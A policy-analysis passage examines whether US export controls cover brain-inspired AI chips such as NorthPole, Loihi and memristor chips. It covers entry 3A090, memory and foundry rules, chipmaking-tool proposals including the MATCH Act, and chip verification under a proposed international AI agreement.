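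Kashif and colleagues' claim about which kinds of chip the export rules cover is too strong. A note to entry 3A090 lists neural processors and in-memory processors, along with GPUs, as examples of covered chips. Total processing performance (TPP) also counts integer arithmetic on the same terms as floating-point arithmetic. Anyone can calculate the TPP of NorthPole, the chip they use as evidence, from IBM's rating.

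Neither TPP nor performance density takes account of memory bandwidth or response time. In IBM's test, 16 NorthPole cards answered each user faster than one H100 did. The cards' combined TPP was about 1.6 times the H100's, but that does not explain the result, because adding more H100s did not make the GPUs answer faster. The first version of the entry, in 2022, also tested how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. NorthPole would have been far below that too, because its card communicates at about 16 gigabytes per second.

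Three parts of the entry are hard to apply to brain-inspired chips.

The entry covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". A memristor crossbar is analog, so a narrow reading would exclude its arithmetic. But the technical notes add up performance over all the processing units on the chip without repeating the word "digital", and most analog chips, including the one from SK hynix and TetraMem, also have a digital processor. For such chips, the broad reading, which counts the analog arithmetic, therefore seems better. The case for covering a purely analog chip is weaker. One note names in-memory processors, but these can also be digital, so the note doesn't settle whether analog ones count.

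The TPP formula counts multiply-accumulate operations, but a spiking chip that uses simple pulses only adds weights, so a literal reading would give it a TPP of zero. A regulator could reasonably treat each addition as a multiplication by one followed by an addition. The formula is easier to apply to Loihi 2, because its messages can carry whole numbers. Intel has rated its Hala Point system, which has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, at up to 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or a TPP of about 140 per chip.

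Anatrix's AX100 is even harder to rate because it solves matrix equations in one analog step. Zuo and colleagues rated their similar circuit by counting the operations a digital processor would need to get the same answer. This gives a large number, but the circuit performs none of those operations.

The treatment of zeros also favours event-driven chips. For chips that can process both sparse and dense matrices, the technical notes use the dense rate, which does not count the gain from skipping operations on zeros. If a spiking chip can skip 80% of a network's operations, it does the same work as a dense chip with five times its TPP. This is the clearest way TPP could understate a neuromorphic chip's performance. The size of the understatement depends on the network, so a regulator could not write a single correction into the formula.

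**Planar transistors.** The performance density formula divides by die area but counts only non-planar dies, so for a chip with only planar dies it divides by zero. One reading is that such a chip has no performance density and can't meet the tests that require one. Treating the density as infinite would make the entry stricter for old transistors than for new ones, which the rule's drafters are very unlikely to have intended. A maker can ask the Bureau to classify its chip.

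The 4,800 TPP threshold doesn't depend on die area, so it applies to planar chips too, though they are unlikely to reach it. At the TPP per square millimetre of Google's first TPU, a chip would need roughly 2,200 mm² of silicon to reach 4,800, and lithography machines can print at most about 860 mm² at a time. A package with three dies of that size could reach the threshold. Better designs would need less silicon, so 28 nm chips could eventually cross it, but the brain-inspired ones built so far are far below it.

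### Two older entries for neural hardware

The Commerce Control List also has two entries for neural hardware that long predate the 2022 controls. They come from a list of goods with both civilian and military uses, maintained by the 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are members, so these entries have wider support than 3A090, an American control.

Entry 3A001.a.9 covers "neural network integrated circuits" but does not define the term or set a performance threshold. Entry 4A004 covers "neural computers", which it defines as devices designed to mimic neurons, with hardware that can change the weights and number of their connections based on earlier data. The United States generally requires a licence to export items under either entry to China.

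The definition of a neural computer fits some brain-inspired hardware quite well. Loihi can change its weights as it runs, and so can the Tsinghua memristor chip that learned to recognise digits. NorthPole runs a finished network with fixed weights, so the definition fits it badly. A computer built from chips that learn might therefore need a licence even if each chip's TPP were very low.

The entry for neural network chips is harder to use. Taken literally, it would cover the neural accelerator in every recent phone, and companies ship those phones to and from China in enormous numbers. In practice the entry must therefore have a narrower meaning, but its text doesn't supply one. Dallin Grimm's assumption that the regulations don't cover neuromorphic chips at all is at least unsafe. (He made the same assumption about optoelectronic chips. Entry 4A004 covers optical computers too, but only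 those whose logic elements are themselves optical, which leaves out chips that merely move data as light.)

### What a limit per chip misses

Entry 3A090 applies its thresholds to each integrated circuit separately. A trillion-parameter model would require roughly 3,700 NorthPole cards. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be 5.9 million, equal to about 370 H100s, but no individual card would meet a threshold.

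For conventional chips, limiting the performance of each chip is a reasonable approximation of limiting the whole system, because training a large model on many weak GPUs requires moving a lot of data between them, which takes time and energy. NorthPole cards exchange little data, so a single card's performance is a much weaker guide to what the whole system can do. A system of these chips still needs far more silicon than a GPU system, and NorthPole can't train the models it runs.

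Two other controls apply to whole systems. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence when covered chips go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total can come from one site or several linked ones. But the control covers only items already in 3A090, except HBM, along with computers in entry 4A090 and related goods. A data centre with only NorthPole cards would contain no covered chips, even if it had the 7,500 cards needed to reach the same total.

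The other control dates from 2022 and restricts chips for supercomputers in China. It defines a supercomputer as a system that reaches a floating-point speed of 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The criticism from Kashif and colleagues fits this control best, because NorthPole works on integers of 8 bits or fewer, so a room full of NorthPole cards would add nothing to that floating-point total.

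### The control on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls because large AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack. It also covers other DRAM that exceeds this limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard.

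NorthPole's on-chip memory delivers 13 terabytes per second on an 800 mm² chip, or about 16 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That is eight times the limit, but the control does not apply because the memory is SRAM inside a processor. Nor does it apply to memristor arrays, which are not DRAM. It could, however, affect a near-memory design that bonds DRAM to the processor. If the maker had to import the DRAM, that memory could meet the definition of HBM before it was bonded. A maker with a domestic supplier, as Wei Shaojun proposes, would not face that problem.

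### Orders placed with a foundry

When a designer orders chips from a foundry, the foundry or another company packages the finished dies. A foundry breaks the rules if it ships a chip above the thresholds without a licence, but it may not know how fast the chip is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for this in January 2025. Customers can misstate a chip's performance. Contracts may forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and the file may not make the performance clear. A packaging company can also combine several modest dies into a product that exceeds the thresholds. Under guidance from 2023, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the Bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the thresholds.

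The January 2025 rule relies on facts a foundry can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the company that packages the chip. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that foundries and packaging companies must presume that an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit" falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The term covers logic chips made at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with non-planar transistors.

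The original rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption. In the first, a designer with approved or authorised status attests that the chip is below the thresholds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes the second, in which the foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and other embargoed countries and attests that the transistor count is under a limit. In the third, an approved packaging company gives the attestation. The basic limit was 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without HBM. NorthPole, with 22 billion transistors, would have been under the basic limit.

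Since November 2026, the National Law Review reports, designers have been unable to use the two routes based on transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are in China, another country in certain control groups, or one of the five newly restricted countries. These designers generally need approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that designers headquartered outside certain allied countries and Taiwan can't become authorised, which affects Israeli firms in particular.

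How export rules treat a brain-inspired chip now depends more on its manufacturing node than on its performance. Suppose a Chinese company ordered a chip like TetraMem's MLX300 from a foreign foundry. The chip can store only 64 million weights, but the foundry would have to presume it was a data-centre chip because it is made at 12 nm. The presumption would not apply if the company ordered a larger, faster chip made at 28 nm.

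A 28 nm chip over the TPP threshold would still need a licence. The foundry would have to learn about the chip's performance from the customer or from other warning signs, a situation the Bureau wanted to end at newer nodes. Transistor count would be little help, because the largest die a machine can print would have only about 11 billion transistors at the density of the GTX Titan X, which has about 8 billion on 600 mm².

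Leaving mature nodes out makes practical sense because foundries use them to make huge numbers of chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment, and hardly any of these chips could reach the thresholds. The gap matters only if someone designs a mature-node chip much faster than those in the table, or if slow chips become useful in large groups.

### Chipmaking tools

The controls on machines depend heavily on the definition of an "advanced-node" chip. It has three parts:

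1. Logic chips with non-planar transistors, or made at 16 or 14 nm and below.
2. NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more.
3. DRAM of roughly the 18 nm half-pitch generation or finer, which the rules now identify by measures such as cell size and density.

Memristor memory is not one of the criteria for an advanced-node chip. The MLX300 qualifies because of its fin-shaped transistors, regardless of what is built above them. A 28 nm chip with planar transistors does not qualify, even if it includes resistive or phase-change memory. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it calibrated its controls to affect advanced-node production without greatly disturbing global supply chains. Mature production is deliberately left outside the controls' main target.

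Some machines need a licence because of what they can do. For lithography, the rules set a limit of 45 nm on the smallest feature a machine can resolve, which they calculate as

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture

This is the Rayleigh formula with k1 set to 0.25, its physical limit. The best immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 36 nm. Dry machines reach about 0.93, which gives 52 nm, so the 45 nm limit covers immersion machines but not dry ones. Until October 2023, the American rule set k1 to 0.35, which put immersion machines at 50 nm and left them out.

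The rules cover an immersion machine only if it also has a dedicated chuck overlay of 2.4 nm or better. This overlay is the error when a machine places a new pattern over one that it printed itself. Machines at 1.5 nm or better form one group, which includes ASML's NXT:2000i and later models. Those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm form a second group, which includes the older NXT:1970i and 1980i. For foreign-made machines in the second group, the American rule focused on buyers that make advanced-node chips. The Netherlands has required its own licences for those two ASML models since September 2024.

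Overlay matters most for multipatterning, which 28 nm chips hardly need. Fabs began making them around 2011, mostly with immersion machines less accurate than today's.

For memristor chips, the lithography controls therefore have these effects:

| Node | Machine for the finest layers | Position under the lithography test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 nm and larger | dry DUV | not covered, because 52 nm is above the limit |
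| 40 to 22 nm, planar | immersion DUV | covered if overlay is 2.4 nm or better |
| 12 nm | immersion DUV with multipatterning | covered, and the chip itself counts as advanced-node |

A licence requirement for immersion machines has not stopped the trade, since Chinese buyers took most of ASML's in 2024.

Under other controls, a Chinese fab's access to tools for a 28 nm chip can depend on who owns the fab and what else it makes. A supplier may need a licence to send even ordinary equipment to a building in China that makes advanced-node chips, so a mature memristor line in the same building could lose access to tools it would otherwise get. The Bureau also restricts what suppliers may sell to companies on its Entity List, which has included SMIC since 2020. In December 2024, the Bureau expanded the list and extended American jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods going to some of the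 listed companies.

### Chips made and used inside China

The foreign direct product rules can in some cases apply American law to a chip that a Chinese fab makes for a Chinese data centre, even though the chip never crosses a border. The rules extend US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, and nearly every modern fab uses some of these. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A Chinese chip that meets the thresholds of 3A090 can therefore be subject to American law without leaving China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using several of Huawei's Ascend chips without its permission could break the rules.

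The United States can't enforce this warning inside China against a company with no business elsewhere. American inspectors have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, and the Chinese government has strong reasons to keep them out. The warning matters mainly to companies that operate abroad, use American suppliers or need access to the dollar.

The export rules for advanced chips do not cover most brain-inspired chips, so the question of enforcement does not arise. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the foreign direct product rules apply only to specific combinations of goods, destinations, buyers and uses. The rule for advanced chips depends on the 3A090 thresholds, and a 28 nm spiking chip with a total processing performance (TPP) in the hundreds is below them. Outside governments can still affect its production through the supply and servicing of immersion lithography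 machines.

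## Options for closing the gap, and their costs

Most brain-inspired chips on mature nodes are far below the thresholds in the American chip rules, and Chinese fabs already own machines that can make them. Governments that see this as a problem could wait for better chips, reword the rules for finished chips, restrict more chipmaking tools, or track the fabs that can add memristors. Lawmakers and think tanks have focused on tools, for reasons related to conventional AI chips.

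### Keep the present rules and watch

Waiting costs little and disrupts no trade. Sastry and colleagues recommend a version of it when they advise governments to revisit periodically which computing technologies they control. A government that waits should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to act. One sign would be a 28 nm chip that used less energy per token than a current GPU when both ran a language model of several billion parameters at the same precision and served many users. Another would be a foundry that guaranteed several conductance levels per memristor across a whole array. The most important sign would be a large model trained successfully on mature-node chips.

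The obvious risk is acting too late, which the American Enterprise Institute says happened with immersion lithography. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement in January 2023, but the Netherlands was still filling gaps in its controls in September 2024, and Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime.

For brain-inspired chips, most of that damage is already done, because Chinese fabs can make them with machines they bought for other purposes. Development is also slow. TetraMem, for example, is nearly three years behind its schedule for mass production. A government that followed the field would probably have years of warning, unless developers kept their results secret. But it would need staff who could understand the results, and McGuire told Congress that the Bureau of Industry and Security needs more technical staff and better analytical tools for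 the controls it already has.

### Reword the chip entry

A few changes of wording could settle the doubts about how entry 3A090 applies to brain-inspired chips.

| Unclear point | Possible wording | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analog arithmetic | count every processing unit, digital or analog | HERMES clearly has a TPP of about 500 |
| Spikes that trigger only additions | count each addition as a multiply-accumulate | simple spiking chips get a TPP above zero |
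| Chips with only planar dies | divide TPP by the area of all logic dies | Google's first TPU gets a density of about 2.2 |
| Circuits that solve equations in one step | name the digital method whose operations count | the AX100 gets a rating that others can check |

The wording for planar dies should apply only to chips whose dies are all planar. Otherwise a maker could lower the density of a fast 7 nm chip by adding a large, cheap 28 nm die to the package.

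None of the planar chips considered so far would need a licence under this wording, because they all have a TPP below 1,600. The change would give makers and regulators certainty with almost no effect on trade, and it would already be in place if someone built a much faster planar chip.

Thresholds low enough to cover today's brain-inspired chips would also cover many other chips. The 65 nm memristor chip from SK hynix and TetraMem has a TPP of about 20, while Microsoft's minimum for an AI laptop, 40 TOPS at 8 bits, is equivalent to a TPP of 320. The current exemption for chips not meant for data centres would exclude the laptops, but it would also exclude most memristor chips, because their makers are aiming at sensors and earphones.

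A test of on-chip memory bandwidth has a similar problem, because a limit low enough to cover NorthPole would soon cover ordinary servers too. NorthPole's cores read their memory at 13 terabytes a second, much faster than an H100 reads its HBM. But a server processor with 64 cores, each reading 64 bytes from its nearest cache three billion times a second, reaches about 12 terabytes a second.

Counting processing power across whole systems would address the weakness of per-chip limits more directly. The November 2026 rule already adds up the TPP of covered chips in a data centre, and the Bureau could extend the count to chips below the thresholds. Operators would have to keep records of every processor they own, and the change would not affect data centres in China that use Chinese chips.

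### Restrict more chipmaking tools

The main proposals differ in which machines they cover, and only the broadest would reach most mature-node chips.

CNAS wants to block all sales of immersion machines to China and stop allied companies from maintaining those already there. It would bring Germany, which supplies the optics, and South Korea, which supplies HBM, into an alliance with Japan and the Netherlands.

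The American Enterprise Institute proposes controlling lithography machines by measurable properties such as wavelength, numerical aperture and overlay. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to any machine good enough to make advanced chips, whoever the buyer was. China might respond by importing components and assembling the machines itself, but the institute argues that this is much harder than buying a complete machine and that controls on components could follow.

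McGuire would go furthest, restricting all DUV machines, including dry ones, and every other tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced chips are made only on wafers of that size, so the rule would be hard to evade by relabelling a fab as mature. He acknowledges that it would also substantially slow China's production of mature chips, but counts this as a benefit because he fears that China will dominate that market.

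Congress has been working on its own version, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (*MATCH Act*, 2026). Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, and BillTrack50 records that a committee voted 36 to 8 in its favour on 22 April.

| Proposal | Lithography machines | Other tools | Servicing | Mature brain-inspired chips affected |
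| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Enterprise Institute | those good enough for advanced chips | key components later | limits on the same machines | some at 40 to 22 nm |
| CNAS | all immersion | none | a halt for immersion machines | 40 to 22 nm |
| MATCH Act | all immersion | tools for named companies | American permission | 40 to 22 nm, and any node at the named companies |
| McGuire | all DUV | all that process 300 mm wafers | limits at advanced fabs | most at 90 nm and finer |

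#### How the MATCH Act would work

The Tom's Hardware article *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill's two mechanisms. The first bans the sale of "chokepoint" tools to anyone in China. The original text named immersion lithography and cryogenic etching, a low-temperature way of cutting deep, narrow holes, but an amendment removed the etching tools. The second names SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and creates a presumption that officials will refuse licences for equipment, parts and technical support for any of their fabs. Officials currently decide case by case which of a listed company's subsidiaries the restrictions cover.

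Lawmakers named whole companies because a company could buy tools for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). For brain-inspired chips, the most important name is Hua Hong, whose business has been mainly in mature processes. It is unclear whether Hua Hong is still on the list, because ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written after the committee vote, lists only SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips.

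A committee draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require American agencies to review the list of chokepoint tools and facilities, but it would make items hard to remove. If the agencies decided that a listed tool was not a key chokepoint, they would have to explain their method and certify that the government had no information to the contrary.

The United States would first ask allies to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, it would extend its own law to their machines through the foreign direct product rule, from which 33 allied countries are now exempt. The technical basis for this is strong. Cymer, a California company, makes the light sources for ASML's machines, and McGuire writes that no foreign toolmaker could remove American technology from its whole supply chain. Reports differ on how long allies would have. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the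 Defense Bill*, an article opposing the bill in the newsletter amuse on X, the Senate text gives 150 days with a possible 90-day extension, while the House text gives 240 days.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who say congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. They had also softened the part on servicing, so that companies like ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called this one's prospects uncertain, mainly because of disputes over military spending and Iran.

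#### Responses from allies and industry

The Dutch government has rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It considers such reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in December and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026). The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop it.

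Japan widened its own controls on equipment for immersion lithography after the 2023 agreement. But ChinaTalk and McGuire report that neither Japan nor the Netherlands does much to stop its companies from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs. American law forbids American companies to do so. This difference explains much of the pressure from Washington, since American toolmakers have lost business in those fabs while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep theirs.

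The commercial cost would be large, but smaller than it would have been in 2024. That year the three leading American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of equipment to China, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion, by McGuire's figures. China accounted for about 40% of every major toolmaker's revenue that year. In the first nine months of 2026 its share of ASML's revenue was down to 19%, though it was higher at Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. CNAS acknowledges that allied toolmakers would bear the losses, while American chip designers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Both CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute expect China to retaliate.

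#### Would tighter controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

The Hindustan Times article argues that the bill would harm Western companies and do little to slow China. Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead, and a ban would give Chinese fabs more reason to buy from local suppliers. The broker Bernstein estimates that those suppliers' share of the Chinese market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

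CNAS replies that China settled on self-sufficiency over a decade ago and will pursue it whatever the United States does. It adds that halting maintenance would force China to divide its few lithography engineers between repairing old machines and developing new ones.

The reply is more convincing for 7 nm chips than for mature ones. The Chinese state may have already decided, but a commercial fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars will normally buy the machine that works best. If it can no longer buy from ASML, Chinese toolmakers gain a large customer that needs neither multipatterning nor the best overlay. That is the easiest market for them to enter, and if one succeeded there, every brain-inspired design at 28 nm would depend on one fewer foreign supplier.

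#### How much tool controls would affect brain-inspired chips

A ban on new immersion machines would hardly limit the supply of these chips. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, presumably counting only immersion models. All 340 could print about 27 million 28 nm wafers a year, under the same assumptions that gave about 7 million for the 90 machines bought in 2024. One percent of those 27 million wafers would be enough for roughly a thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model on a 28 nm version of NorthPole. The fabs would have to give up only a small amount of other production to make room.

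Withholding maintenance could do more, because it would affect machines that China already has. But it would probably affect conventional AI chips first, because a machine whose overlay has slipped too far for multipatterning at 7 nm may still be accurate enough for single exposures at 28 nm. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited in the Hindustan Times article, also warns that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff.

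Only McGuire's proposal covers dry lithography machines. Under the others, a 65 nm memristor line would keep its lithography supply unless it belonged to a company named in the MATCH Act. McGuire's proposal is limited to 300 mm wafers, so it would not cover 200 mm fabs, which can make chips at 130 and 180 nm.

### Track the fabs that can add memristors

Governments could also ask which fabs can make memristors for computing. About ten manufacturers have announced resistive or phase-change memory, but nearly all of them developed it for storage. TSMC, through its work for TetraMem, is the clearest example of a foundry that makes analog computing chips. A reporting rule could require foundries in allied countries to tell their governments when a customer orders large memristor arrays with many levels per cell. The rule would cost little because there are so few customers.

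Foreign suppliers' lead in memristors might be a chokepoint for a time. But adding memristors to chips is far easier to copy than EUV lithography, and SMIC had samples of resistive memory as early as 2017. Learning to program millions of memristors accurately and keep them stable is harder than adding them, because much of the knowledge comes from running a process at volume. Foreign suppliers might therefore keep an advantage for some years, but probably not for decades.

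It would also be hard to tell which orders to report. The same films store software in a washing machine's microcontroller and weights in an analog processor. A foundry could recognize an analog design from its circuits, such as a converter for every column, but it may have no right to examine them. A rule could make customers declare the purpose, but a dishonest customer could describe the array as storage. The rule would not cover digital spiking and near-memory chips, because they need no memristors.

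Tracking therefore makes more sense for early warning than for denial. A government that was otherwise waiting could use it to learn when analog memristor chips were leaving the laboratory.

### Why mature nodes are harder to govern

Controlling leading-edge production requires the cooperation of a few companies, but many more are involved in mature production. TrendForce counted 44 fabs operating in China in late 2023 and 22 under construction, most of them for mature processes. Other countries have also been opening mature fabs, which have more toolmakers to choose from than leading-edge fabs do.

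Mature fabs also supply industries outside AI. The Hindustan Times article says China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into consumer electronics and cars. That looks high, since McGuire puts China's share of all mature chips at 34% in 2023 and Taiwanese foundries also make many 28 nm chips. Even at the lower share, a ban on new DUV machines would tighten supply as demand grew. It would also limit production of older memory chips while manufacturers are counting on Chinese supply to bring down prices.

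China can also cause shortages. In October 2025, during a dispute with the Dutch government over the chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. The parts were simple and cheap, but within weeks carmakers in several countries warned that production might stop.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security was still trying to spare mature chip production to protect global supply chains. American policy has since moved towards treating mature chips as a problem in their own right. The US Trade Representative concluded an investigation of China's mature-chip industry in December 2025 and announced tariffs that would start at zero and rise in June 2027. The MATCH Act summary in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Congressman Baumgartner's office, describes a countrywide ban on tools for both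 "advanced and legacy chips".

A tariff protects other countries' chipmakers from cheap imports but does not stop a Chinese fab from making chips for a Chinese data centre. The tool ban would limit mature-node production, though its sponsors want it mainly to prevent 7 nm chips. If Congress passes it, mature-node AI hardware will come under tighter control even though no one has shown that it is dangerous.

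### Counting chips and fabs under an international agreement

Export controls are meant to keep hardware from a rival, whereas an arms-control agreement on AI would need each side to show the other how much it had. The most detailed draft of such an agreement was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap the computation used in training and require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners did with them.

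Measured by TPP, 16 H100s equal about 158 NorthPole cards. IBM's planned 440-card system would be above the limit, but its 84-card system would be below it, even though that system can serve an 8-billion-parameter model to 28 users faster than GPUs typically do. A cap on training would still work, because NorthPole cannot train models. If an agreement also relied on limiting how many copies of a dangerous model a country could run, it would have to measure a system's actual performance as well as its rated operations.

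Inspecting the fabs would be harder. Few leading-edge fabs exist, and each makes a small range of large chips. A 28 nm fab might process 40,000 wafers a month for dozens of customers. At an ordinary defect rate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 255 wafers of the 28 nm version of NorthPole, or 0.6% of one such fab's monthly output. Normal variation in yield could hide a diversion of that size, so counting wafers would not be enough.

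The finished system might be easier to find than the wafers, but its electricity use would not reveal it. At the power per card that IBM measured, about 7,400 cards would draw close to a megawatt, and many factories use more than that. Location tracking would not help either. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act is part of the same defence package as the MATCH Act. It would require tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so a chip that never left the country where it was made would carry no tracker.

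If mature fabs mattered, the parties to an agreement would have to declare them as well as their advanced fabs, and report orders for large logic dies and dense memristor arrays. Inspectors would need access to the companies that package and test such chips, because thousands of large processors are harder to hide there than among a fab's wafers. The definition of an AI chip would also have to explicitly include analog and spiking processors. These measures would expose the commercial secrets of far more companies than a treaty limited to leading-edge fabs would.

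The parties might prefer to prevent the chips from being developed at all. The institute's draft would prohibit research that threatens the parties' ability to verify the agreement, and this could plausibly include work on capable AI hardware that ordinary fabs can make. But university laboratories in many countries study memristors and spiking circuits, often for sensors, medical devices and other small products. Officials would have to judge which of these projects might one day support a large model, and even the researchers running them could not tell on present evidence.
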